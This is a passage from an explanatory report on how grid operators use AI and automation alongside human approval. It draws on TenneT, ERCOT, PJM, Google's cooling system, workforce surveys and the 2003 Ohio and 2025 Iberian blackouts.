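Groeneveld and colleagues also tried an evolutionary algorithm, which improves plans through repeated mutation and selection. Its best version found nine of the 83 trade-offs and no plan without overloads. An operator who saw only those results might reasonably have concluded that switching couldn't solve the problem, and might have paid for redispatch. Human approval lets a reviewer reject bad plans, but it doesn't protect against this error, because the reviewer can't choose a plan the software never found.

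The exact method was tested on only one day, with a fixed forecast. The test used the DC approximation, so the plans could still cause voltage problems, and it did not compare the method with GridOptions. The search takes under three minutes, but the software must first calculate the flows for all the arrangements, which is a substantial computation.

Another planner learns by trial and error beforehand and then produces a day-ahead plan in four to seven minutes. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tested it on historical TenneT data and projects, from current congestion costs, that grid companies could save millions of euros a year, though no company has realized these savings.

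TenneT now uses ReFlow, an in-house platform for security and congestion studies. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that ReFlow runs standard processes at least ten times faster than TenneT's earlier software, which was falling behind as the data grew. The control room can therefore run more studies or get results sooner, but the figure doesn't cover what operators do with those results.

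NESO, the public company that balances Great Britain's grid, compared several tools for choosing grid arrangements. It found that they weren't integrated with the systems that grid companies use to monitor and control equipment, and that their interfaces were underdeveloped for control rooms. An operator might have to copy a plan from one system into another before testing it, which can take time and introduce mistakes.

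### Forecasts and pilots in the United States

American grid companies mostly use AI to inform people, and several of their more ambitious tools are still pilots. ERCOT described its tools in August 2025, and *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes PJM's.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts | Status when described |
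| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERCOT battery and large-load forecasts | Operating data | Forecasts from two hours to a week ahead | ERCOT staff | In use |
| ERCOT price checker | Dispatch data and prices | Likely pricing errors and their causes | Market staff | In development |
| PJM load-cut planner | Outages and overloads | Groups of customers to disconnect | Operator, after checking | Tested, not adopted |
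| PJM rulebook chatbot | Manuals and market rules | Answers to questions | PJM staff | Pilot |

ERCOT's battery forecast predicts the charge of each battery and of the whole fleet, and updates every hour. It addresses a fairly new problem: an operator who is counting on a battery for the evening needs to know its charge as well as its rating. A battery that can deliver 100 MW but has only 50 megawatt-hours left will be empty after half an hour at full output. The tool averages seven machine-learning models and uses a separate neural network for some extreme weather. A second tool forecasts the demand of large customers that can reduce their consumption.

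A forecast can improve without changing any decision. For example, the average error could fall from 300 MW to 200 MW while the operator still holds 1,000 MW in reserve. To show that the tool improved operations, ERCOT would have to compare measures such as reserve costs or emergency actions with and without it, in similar weather.

The price checker has a clearer baseline, because ERCOT currently finds pricing errors with a set of rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Early results suggest that the new tool finds errors and their causes faster, though ERCOT doesn't say by how much. Market staff do this work, so the tool takes no decision away from the control room. Most of the other uses in ERCOT's paper, including language models that would recommend emergency actions to operators, are only possibilities.

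PJM has been unusually open about AI projects that didn't work. A model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids did exceptionally well on some of them, but volunteers had built it alongside their normal jobs and PJM had nobody to maintain it. Another project showed a storm crossing the grid as a trail of unusual demand, but produced no recommendations for responding to it. A third sorted outage requests to find the ones that would bring new equipment into service, which is slow and error-prone when people do it. Each company's requests needed different preparation, which made the process too complex to deploy, so PJM left the job with people. None of these projects got far enough for operators to accept or reject the AI's advice on shift.

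The load-cut planner comes closest to a serious control-room decision. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers before another failure could start a cascade. The grid had 16 transmission outages and PJM had to guard against 10 possible further failures, but its tools and procedures were suited to handling one failure and one overload at a time. The planner calculates how much demand to cut to relieve several overloads together, and uses machine learning to offer alternative groups of customers to disconnect. It passed its tests, but according to Walter and colleagues, an internal discussion suggested that operators would still have to verify a plan before sending it out.

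That precaution is sensible, but nobody can check a plan for 10 possible failures by hand in a storm, so the operator would verify it with another simulation. The operator adds knowledge from outside the model, such as which hospital has no backup generator. PJM could help operators apply that knowledge by showing which critical customers each alternative would cut off.

PJM tested the chatbot for several months and found "the potential to significantly enhance staff productivity". Walter and colleagues don't quantify that potential. Looking up rules takes up staff time, but quicker answers aren't evidence that operators run the grid better.

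AI tools also need people to maintain them. In the spring of 2020, pandemic restrictions reduced PJM's weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4 percent. A model trained only on earlier years would have repeatedly forecast too much demand. Walter and colleagues add that performance can decline gradually, which makes it hard to know when to retrain a model or go back to an older method. The work of maintaining a tool therefore offsets some of the hours it saves in the control room.

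The national laboratories' tools are at an earlier stage. The laboratory formerly called NREL is working on alarm analysis, meant to help operators find the one fault behind many alarms, and on eGridGPT, the assistant that tests its suggestions on a simulated copy of the grid. PNNL's work with Amazon on fast changes in data centres' demand was at the testing stage in 2026. The laboratories intend a person to stay involved in each case. These are research systems, like Argonne's GridMind, and a good demonstration wouldn't show that they improve on what operators do on a normal shift.

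### A study that runs a thousand times faster

The largest claimed gain is in planning. Speakers at the July 2026 summit of the Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's programme for applying AI to science and energy, claimed that connection studies could run up to a thousand times faster. Planners use these studies to work out what equipment a new power station or large customer would require, usually years before operators have to deal with the result.

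How much time this saves depends on how much of the process is computing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical US power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years, or about 1,800 days, to go from connection request to operation. As an illustration, if computers were running studies for 60 of those days, a thousandfold speed-up would cut the 60 days to about an hour and a half and shorten the whole process by about 3 percent. The rest of the time goes to work such as correcting applications, negotiating who pays, getting permits and building.

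The saving could be larger in practice, because planners often have to repeat a study when one applicant withdraws and the costs shift to the others. Faster studies would also let planners test many more combinations of weather, demand and failures, which could make the decision better as well as quicker. But if the speed comes from a learned model that approximates the full simulation, planners also have to check the model's errors. If it misses an overload, system operators could have to manage the resulting congestion long after the connection was approved.

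The same arithmetic applies in a control room. Suppose an operator needs four minutes to gather information, ten to run a study, six to compare the options and ten to arrange the action by phone.

| Speed of the study | Time for the study | Time for the whole decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As now | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10 times faster | 1 minute | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.6 seconds | About 20 minutes |

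Making a ten-minute study ten times faster saves nine minutes, which could be enough to call on a power station that would otherwise start too late. Making it another hundred times faster saves less than one more minute. If the faster software also returns 30 options instead of three, the operator may spend longer comparing them than the computer saved. In the incident that Koster watched, the wrong forecast and the wait for producers were bigger problems for the operator than the study.

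### Where software acts without approval

In some parts of the electricity system, software acts without a person approving each action. On a "self-healing" local network, sensors detect the heavy current that a fault draws. The software works out which section contains the fault, opens the switches on either side, and then closes another switch to supply the healthy sections from a neighbouring line, if that line has spare capacity. The US Energy Department's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers five utilities, where these systems reduced the number of customers interrupted by up to 45 percent and the total minutes of interruption by up to 51 percent for an outage. These are the best results, not averages, and the baseline is an estimate because nobody can repeat the same fault without the software.

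The report also found that fully automatic systems typically saved more minutes than systems in which an operator checked the switching first. For this job, waiting for approval measurably reduced the benefit to customers. Much of the software follows rules that engineers wrote, so the result is stronger evidence for automation than for machine learning.

Software also controls batteries. Tesla's Autobidder, which has run at the Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia, decides when to offer a battery's power to the market and at what price. The market operator's software then dispatches the battery every five minutes. People choose the bidding strategy and limits, but having them approve each bid would defeat the purpose of automating the bidding. The gain from good bidding goes first to the battery's owner. It can add work for system operators, who have to know how much energy the bidding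 software has left for the evening. ERCOT's forecast is meant to provide that information.

Alliander, a Dutch distribution company, is working on a case closer to congestion management. Its presentation (Alliander, 2026) sets out measures for crowded parts of its network, including, in order, prices that attract customers to quieter hours, flexibility bought on the day-ahead and intraday markets, and real-time curtailment if needed. The process includes a step in which a person or a program verifies the solution. Which of the two does this would determine whether the process is at level 5 or level 6.

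*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu province, China. Every five minutes, it reads the state of the grid and, in less than a second, calculates settings that keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. The researchers tested it on snapshots of the real grid. Those tests are stronger evidence than a 14-bus simulation, but measurements taken after grid equipment was adjusted would be stronger still.

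Google's data centres offer the clearest example of one system moving from advice to control. They aren't part of the grid, but their cooling also involves many interacting machines, and failure has serious consequences. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. Operators at first carried out the system's recommendations themselves, but found that this took too much effort and supervision.

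By 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and picks the best one that meets its safety constraints. It discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can switch from AI control to the ordinary rule-based system at any time.

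Energy savings grew from about 12 percent at the start to around 30 percent after some months, as the software collected more data. All these figures come from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. The 40 percent saving with advice and the 30 percent saving with autonomous control come from different periods and conditions, so they don't show that advice worked better. Google also kept the autonomous system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for more safety.

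### What made the handover acceptable

These systems use very different technology, but in each case someone had limited what the software could do, arranged for something else to take over, and made most of its actions easy to undo.

| System | Limit on its actions | What takes over | How easily people can undo an action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-healing local network | A few switches, with a check of spare capacity | Relays, then operators and repair crews | Usually by moving the switches back |
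| Battery | Its power rating and stored energy | Other reserves on the grid | Output changes in seconds, but recharging takes hours |
| Google's cooling | A narrow range of settings | Local rule-based controls | By changing the settings again |
| Remedy for line B | Potentially many substations and plants | An operator who may have lost track | Easily at first, but not once other lines trip |

A fourth condition, frequent feedback, also helped Google. The software acted every five minutes, and each action produced a result to learn from, so engineers could find out on ordinary days whether it was working. A program for cutting off customers in a major storm might act once in several years, and its designers would have to rely on simulations.

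The remedy for line B only partly meets these conditions, but a grid company could bring it closer by letting software use only a handful of switching plans that engineers had already checked, limiting each redispatch to a few megawatts, and having a separate program test every action just before execution. The action would have to stop if an operator objected or the measurements looked wrong. GridOptions' fixed shortlist already resembles the first limit, although TenneT introduced it so that people could understand the plans.

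A fallback is harder to provide for congestion software than for Google's AI, which hands over to a working control system. If congestion software stops during a difficult evening, an operator who may not have solved such a problem by hand for months has to take over. A grid company could instead have the software return to a safe arrangement worked out in advance, but on the congested day that Groeneveld and colleagues studied, the normal arrangement was itself overloaded after a failure.

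Any arrangement, with or without human approval, also needs a record of what the AI system read and did, which some utilities still couldn't reconstruct in October 2026. With a planner like GridOptions, this is fairly simple. The company can save the forecast, the grid model, the software version, the random weights and the plans on the operator's screen, then rerun the search. A language-model agent's work is harder to reconstruct because the agent may choose which documents to read and which tools to call, and may answer the same question differently the next time. The company therefore has to save each step as it happens.

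Without a record of what the system showed the operator, the claim that a human can answer for the decision becomes much weaker. Suppose an operator approves a plan at 16:50 using a forecast that the system replaces at 17:00, and the line trips at 17:20. The operator can truthfully say the plan looked safe, but an investigator who sees only the new forecast cannot tell whether the software gave bad advice, the operator missed a warning, or both did well with the information they had.

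## Surveys and workforce data: what productivity gains do to operators' jobs

An operator is more likely to catch bad advice if they have time to examine it. When an AI tool saves time, the grid company decides how to use that time. It could employ fewer operators, give the same operators more to do, or let them spend the time checking advice and practising without the tool. Human approval is most useful if operators keep the saved time, and NERC has warned that they may not.

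### What NERC's respondents expected

NERC's 2024 white paper includes a survey with 47 responses, about 40 percent of them from managers or directors. Of the respondents, 97 percent agreed that AI systems need humans to work properly, and 12 percent feared for their jobs. While 84 percent expected AI to help in high-stakes situations, only 53 percent thought they would notice if it gave a bad answer.

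Three of these percentages don't fit a base of 47. For example, 45 out of 47 is 96 percent and 46 is 98 percent, so no number of people gives 97. Either some respondents skipped those questions or NERC added up already rounded percentages. A base of 32 would fit all four figures if NERC rounded 12.5 down to 12. The table uses this inferred base and includes the 95 percent range that chance alone would produce in a random sample.

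| View | Reported | People, if 32 answered | Range for a random sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI needs humans to work properly | 97% | 31 | 84–99% |
| Fear for own job | 12% | 4 | 5–28% |
| AI will help in high-stakes situations | 84% | 27 | 68–93% |
| Would notice a bad answer | 53% | 17 | 36–69% |

The real uncertainty is larger, because respondents chose to take part and people interested in AI were probably more likely to volunteer. The survey shows that some people in the industry hold these opinions, but it doesn't measure how common they are among operators on shift.

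The low figure for job fears may partly reflect who answered. If 13 of the 32 respondents were managers and none of them worried about their own jobs, the four worried people would be 21 percent of the rest.

The 97 percent figure is also weak evidence about who respondents think should make decisions. Someone could agree that AI needs humans because they think an operator should approve every action, but a supporter of autonomous control could also agree, because engineers have to retrain the model each year.

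The answers about high stakes and bad advice are more worrying when combined. If the same 32 people answered both questions, at least 10 of them expected AI to help in high-stakes situations but didn't expect to notice a bad answer. Their doubts could make them check more carefully, but the 17 who thought they would notice may have underestimated automation bias.

### Executives, operators and unions

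Surveys of executives have more respondents, but those respondents work further from the control room. In POWER, a trade magazine, Andrew Bordine of the engineering-services firm Actalent cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives at utilities, oil and gas companies, and renewable energy companies. Of these executives, 96 percent called AI a strategic focus, but 42 percent were still exploring it or in the early stages of introducing it. Bordine doesn't say who ran the survey, and he reports no findings from it about jobs. He advises that a human should always verify the output and make the final decision, but he doesn't discuss how long that takes.

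The consultancy BRG's *AI in Energy* (2026) covers 100 energy executives, half of them from clean-energy companies. Of those 50, 38 percent had introduced AI in grid management and another 54 percent planned to. BRG also reports that AI had "fundamentally improved efficiency" in grid management for 42 percent. The percentages only work out if BRG put this question just to executives whose companies already used AI for grid management, which would mean that eight of 19 people reported the improvement. Grid management here also includes forecasting and demand response, and many clean-energy producers have no grid control room.

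KPMG's *Energy CEOs look to AI to drive transformation and sustainability* (2025) found that 40 percent of the chief executives surveyed in energy, natural resources and chemicals were retraining people in roles affected by AI. The figure counts any company that has started retraining, so the training could range from an afternoon on a new screen to months in a simulator.

Other surveys suggest that any effect on staffing will come slowly. National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026) found that 84 percent of the organisations surveyed take more than a year to get a project from pilot to full rollout, up from 66 percent in 2024. The reasons respondents gave included a shortage of workers skilled in AI. National Grid Partners invests in start-ups that sell to utilities, so it has little reason to exaggerate the delays. S&P Global (2026) surveyed IT and business staff at utilities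 and oil and gas companies, and concluded that companies had not always planned or managed their AI use well and that short-term returns were inconsistent.

Less of this research draws on operators' own views. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, collected questionnaires from 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators regarded automation as essential because a more volatile grid needs more active balancing. But they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Svensson and colleagues attribute some of this hesitation to past experience with outdated systems and too many tools.

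Fifteen people can't represent a profession, but their complaint about tools is specific and believable. A company may add a program that saves ten minutes on one task but gives the operator another screen to watch. Their account of balancing also suggests that management may not always be to blame for a heavier workload, because balancing the grid can take up the time a tool saves even if managers add no work.

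Union evidence concerns workers in general. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, surveyed more than 1,200 workers, and Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports that 95 percent wanted a human to decide on hiring, firing and pay. The dispute in control rooms is over a different kind of decision, the kind workers make themselves. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, also wants AI to "augment" workers rather than replace them. Grid companies use the same word, but Shuler includes job security and a say for workers in how employers introduce AI, and giving an operator final approval guarantees neither. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* reports that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which represents many utility employees, opposes bans on building data centres,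 saying the bans would eliminate union jobs.

### How many operators there are

The US government counts system operators as "power distributors and dispatchers", a category that covers local distribution as well as transmission. There were 8,600 of them in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. The bureau projects 8,700 in 2035, an increase of about 1 percent, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

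The 4 percent decline that people sometimes quote instead is for a larger group of 43,700 workers, most of whom run power stations. Power station jobs account for the whole decline.

Job projections for dispatchers have changed. *Power Distributors and Dispatchers*, from the careers website Roadtrip Nation, gives a fall of 6.6 percent for 2023 to 2033. *Browse by Industry*, from the US government's occupational database O*NET, lists "Decline" for 2024 to 2034. The outlook improved slightly while grid companies were taking up AI, but this doesn't mean AI improved it. In a workforce of 8,600, the gap between a 6.6 percent fall and 1 percent growth is only about 650 jobs, which a change in the expected growth of the grid could easily explain.

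The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects smart-grid technology to limit the number of dispatchers, though its explanation doesn't mention AI. It notes that some of their tasks, such as rerouting power during an outage, suit automation, but it also expects the grid's complexity to keep some dispatchers in work. It links productivity to jobs more directly for power stations, where it expects modernised control rooms to automate some tasks and make operators more efficient, "which limits the opportunity for new jobs". Managers of grid control rooms could apply the same logic.

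Forecasts like this are older than the current AI tools. In 2008 the Bureau of Labor Statistics was already projecting that employment in the electric power industry would fall between 2006 and 2016, with openings as older workers left. The workforce has been fairly stable since then. Data USA's *Power plant operators, distributors, & dispatchers*, which counts the larger group differently, puts it at 47,200 in 2014 and 48,533 in 2024, an increase of 2.8 percent.

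Retirement and turnover will probably affect control rooms more than job cuts will in the next few years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 3,400 openings a year in the larger group, all of them to replace people who retire, leave the workforce or change occupation, but it doesn't give retirements separately. For dispatchers alone, O*NET lists about 800 openings a year, or roughly 9 percent of the dispatcher workforce.

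New dispatchers typically need several years of training and experience on the job to become fully competent. If this takes three years and companies fill every opening with a beginner, about 2,400 dispatchers, more than a quarter of the total, are still learning at any time. The true share is probably lower because some recruits will already have experience. Still, many of the people checking AI advice in the 2030s may never have managed congestion without it, so they may never have acquired the skill that veterans can lose by using the tool.

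The bureau also expects electricity use to rise, so if the number of dispatchers barely changes, each will be responsible for more electricity. That doesn't necessarily mean more decisions, but the Nordic operators' experience suggests that the number of decisions is growing too. On this evidence, a heavier workload for each operator seems more likely than a large cut in their numbers.

### How saved time turns into quick approval

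NERC's warning is about what happens when a tool succeeds:

1. The tool saves operators time.
2. Management sees spare capacity and gives them more duties.
3. They have less time to check each piece of advice.
4. Checking turns into approval.

In this sequence, operators can stop checking without anyone deciding that they should. The written procedure can stay the same throughout, with a person approving every action.

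AI advice may not save operators time. The expert in the pilot by Wenskovitch and colleagues often took longer with it than without it. If management adds duties based on a vendor's estimate of the time saved, operators could have more work and no extra time to do it.

The second step is a prediction about managers that NERC's survey doesn't test. There are reasons to expect it, because a company has to justify the cost of the tool and an operator who is checking a recommendation can look idle. Peter Smith of BRG argues that "decision latency", the time taken to reach a decision, can be a more important measure of performance than raw accuracy in volatile energy systems. That is reasonable when a line is about to trip. But if latency were a target for every decision, an operator who spent five minutes finding an error would look worse than one who approved the error in ten seconds.

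The third step is arithmetic. If an operator spends an entire hour reviewing advice, 12 recommendations allow five minutes each and 30 allow two. Other duties reduce this further:

minutes per recommendation = (60 − minutes of other duties) / recommendations per hour

| Recommendations per hour | No other duties | 24 minutes of other duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1 minute 12 seconds |

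Job cuts, like extra duties, leave operators less time for each recommendation. Two operators who share 24 recommendations an hour have five minutes for each one. If the company removes one operator, the other has two and a half minutes for each.

Two minutes may be enough for an operator to read a recommendation and look at the predicted flows, but probably not to run another simulation or call a substation. Those checks are the most likely to reveal information the software lacks.

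The joint-error formula shows how this could affect results. On the ordinary day in the earlier example, the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time and the operator wrongly overrides 0.5 percent of its good advice. Suppose the operator catches half of the AI's errors with five minutes for each recommendation, but only a fifth with two minutes.

| | 12 an hour | 30 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations in a 12-hour shift | 144 | 360 |
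| Errors caught | 50% | 20% |
| Bad actions per shift, with the operator | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Bad actions per shift, AI alone | 2.9 | 7.2 |

The operator handles two and a half times as many recommendations and lets through three and a half times as many bad actions. At that point, review does slightly more harm than good, though a manager who counted only completed decisions would see a large rise in productivity.

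These catch rates are invented, and the extra 216 decisions could be worth having. Some might fix overloads that nobody would otherwise have dealt with until they got worse, and many might be simple enough to check at a glance. The key factor is how quickly the catch rate falls as the time per decision shrinks, which a grid company could measure in a simulator before changing anyone's workload.

### Reserving the time for checking and practice

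The obvious reply to NERC is that the second step is a choice, because a company can decide in advance to let operators keep the time they save. How much this helps depends on what they do with it.

Suppose a tool saves an hour in a 12-hour shift, and the company reserves 40 minutes of it for checking the tool's recommendations and 20 for practice. The checking time would add only about 17 seconds to each of 144 recommendations, but four minutes to each if operators used it just for the ten with the most serious consequences. The practice time would total 50 hours over a year of 150 shifts, enough for regular sessions without the tool.

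A company could also limit how much advice reaches one operator. If a proper check takes four minutes and other duties take 24 minutes of every hour, the operator can review nine recommendations an hour. The company then has to decide whether a tenth should wait, go to a colleague, or be left to the software if the action is small and reversible. Waiting may be dangerous and a colleague costs money, so the limit gives up some of the productivity that justified the tool. A better tool might send fewer recommendations. PNNL's engineers want AI that helps "triage information", as AZoM reports, although software that hides minor problems can also hide a serious one.

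These surveys include no example of a company that reserves the saved time in this way. TenneT does something similar with GridOptions, whose developers review new switching plans with operators before adding them to the shortlist. This moves part of the checking to a time when no line is about to trip, but it doesn't limit operators' other duties when they later use a plan.

Retraining programmes like the ones KPMG counted also don't guarantee operators time on shift to question the software. An operator can learn how to do this in a classroom and then return to a desk that receives 30 recommendations an hour.

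A company could test whether operators still check recommendations by recording how long each one stays on the screen before approval and how often the operator opens the supporting data. If the typical approval takes eight seconds, the operator is unlikely to be reviewing anything. Long approval times would be weaker evidence of review, since the operator might have been on the phone. Simulator sessions with deliberately wrong advice would directly measure how often operators catch it.

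An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) says most utilities couldn't reconstruct what their AI systems did. Many companies would need better records before they could tell whether a quick approval was careless or the advice was easy to verify.

Better information may come from New York. On 17 September 2026, the state's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The regulator cited a "growing dependency" on the technology. The lists will identify control rooms where the regulator could ask how many recommendations each person handles in an hour, though they won't show how busy operators are.

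## Blackouts and other incidents: when human control failed and when automation did

Approval times and simulator sessions can show how well operators check advice on ordinary days. Official investigations provide the best evidence about the worst days, because investigators reconstruct events to the second and can compare the time people had with the time they needed. Investigators did not attribute either of the two large blackouts described here to AI, but the blackouts do test the claims about human and automatic control that both sides of the argument rely on.

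### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the lost demand at 61,800 MW and the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion. Some places had no power for four days. The trouble started at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, nearly two hours before the blackout.

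| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| 15:05 | The first of three 345-kilovolt (kV) lines trips |
| 15:39 | The 138 kV network beneath them begins to collapse |
| 16:05:57 | Another 345 kV line, Sammis-Star, trips |
| 16:10:36 | Lines and power stations in Michigan start tripping in quick succession |
| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection |
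| 16:12 | The separated area has broken up into several islands |

Nothing on the screens of FirstEnergy's operators showed that the alarm software had failed, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. When a neighbouring company phoned at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and reconnected itself, the operators had no alarm for it and discounted the call. This was an error of omission, like those Skitka and colleagues had found four years earlier in students using a computer aid.

 

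The regional body that should have backed up FirstEnergy, the Midwest Independent System Operator, also lacked a reliable picture of the grid. Its state estimator was a program that worked out the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements. The program was down for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had switched off its automatic trigger to fix a problem and forgotten to switch it back on. It recovered at 16:04, two minutes before Sammis-Star tripped.

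The three 345 kV lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:42 had all sagged into trees. The first was carrying only 44 percent of its rated power. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and staff at neighbouring control rooms and power stations phoned in reports that didn't match FirstEnergy's screens. Its operators took much of that hour to realise the screens were wrong.

Better decision support could have changed what happened here. Sammis-Star tripped 61 minutes after the first line failed, which was long enough for a person to act. The investigators calculated that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented the cascade. That is about 2 percent of the demand eventually lost. But operators would not have cut off a city's customers without knowing that the grid was in danger.

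The operators lacked fairly basic support. A simple watchdog program could have warned them that the alarm software had stopped, and a working state estimator would have shown which lines were out of service. An AI planner using the same outdated data would have recommended remedies for conditions that had already changed. It also would not have flagged a line at 44 percent of its rating as a risk without data on the trees near it.

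After Sammis-Star tripped, the operators had less than five minutes before the fastest part of the cascade, and most of them still didn't understand what was happening. The Northeast then broke away in nine seconds, starting at 16:10:36, and only automatic equipment could act in that time. A scheme to disconnect customers around Cleveland automatically when the voltage fell could have acted earlier, even if no one understood the situation.

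Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarised the causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which grids need to support voltage. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force instead grouped them as inadequate system understanding, situational awareness, tree trimming and diagnostic support from the regional coordinators. "Operator error" is a poor label because the operators' tools had stopped working without any warning. The blackout is evidence of the need for better tools, but also of the danger of depending on a tool that can fail unnoticed.

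### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Voltage that rose too high caused the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the official investigation. The 49-member panel included experts from the affected Spanish and Portuguese grid companies, but engineers from Austria and Hungary led it.

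Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage when it supplies reactive power and lowers the voltage when it absorbs it. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which tends to raise the voltage. Operators can lower it by connecting a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power.

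ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) separates the manual controls from the automatic ones. The table adds details from *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US electricity research institute.

| Control | How it worked | Weakness that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines | Operators switched them | Reconnecting lines raised the voltage |
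| Shunt reactors | Operators switched nearly all of them | Many were disconnected when the voltage surged |
| Transformer settings | Some manual, some automatic | Automatic ones could lag behind fast changes |
| Conventional power stations | Automatic | Some absorbed less reactive power than required |
| Wind and solar plants | Reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | No response to voltage |
| Electronic converters | Automatic | Few, and in the north |

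The fixed ratio for wind and solar plants worsened the voltage problem. At a power factor of 0.98, one end of the range that EPRI gives, a plant producing 100 MW absorbs about 20 megavars, the unit of reactive power. If it halves its output because the electricity price has turned negative, it absorbs only 10 megavars, even if the voltage is already too high. EPRI says almost no other grid with a large share of renewable plants runs them this way.

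EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. If they were spread evenly from 9:00 to 12:30, operators made about one every two minutes. Control-room security software typically updates every five or ten minutes, so the grid could have changed several times between one set of results and the next. EPRI warns that this much switching can impair situational awareness, though it notes that no report documents which tools the Spanish control room had.

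Then the grid began to oscillate, with power swinging back and forth between regions. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the first episode lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and the second from 12:19 to 12:22. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol by reconnecting lines, reducing the flow from Spain to France, and setting a direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power.

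These measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. Lower exports reduced the load on the lines, and the reconnected lines supplied more reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. The voltage stayed within its permitted range, so the measures would have looked successful at 12:22.

At 12:32, about 58 percent of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The voltage then started to rise. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW more across several provinces in the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid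 was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe's.

The operators therefore had 57 seconds between the start of the climb and the first large trip, and 22 seconds after that. According to the panel's slides, they couldn't connect the remaining reactors in time, though the slides don't give the number of minutes it takes to switch one by hand. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considers manual decisions and operation too slow for events this fast.

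### Earlier chances to prevent the Iberian blackout

Earlier in the day, people had more time to make decisions. A power station in Andalusia that was due to help control voltage on 28 April had become unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but that morning the Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, assessed the grid's security and decided it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI found that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025.

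Red Eléctrica (2025) states that its calculations assumed every power station would meet its legal obligations on voltage, but several didn't. This is a real example of the problem with line B's wrong rating, because an operator who checked the plan would have relied on the same assumption. A tool that compared each power station's promised reactive power with its actual output might have found the discrepancy.

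Operators also had about ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the surge to reconnect reactors by hand, but they had little reason to do so while the voltage was within limits. pv magazine reports that they had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. Such a display would clearly be decision support.

The panel recommended both better information and more automation. According to Power Magazine, it said grid companies should make reactive power margins visible in real time and switch shunt reactors automatically. It also said generators should respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, and Spain should adopt the normal European range of 380 to 420 kV, because its own rules had allowed up to 435 kV. Grid companies, distributors and power producers should hold regular joint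 drills. None of the recommendations in that account mentions AI, and a reactor can be set to switch on at a voltage threshold without machine learning.

The panel did not blame the operators either. In its slides, it expressly avoids assigning liability and presents manual reactor switching as one of many interacting causes. More than 100 manual actions in a morning are a reason to automate some of them, partly so operators can focus on the rest.

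### When automatic equipment made it worse

Some equipment in Spain automatically disconnected too early. The transmission side of the Granada transformer was at 417.9 kV when it tripped, below even the stricter European limit. Near Badajoz, the last readings before the trips were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, just under Spain's limit of 435 kV. Power Magazine reports that some plants had set their protection below the required thresholds, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

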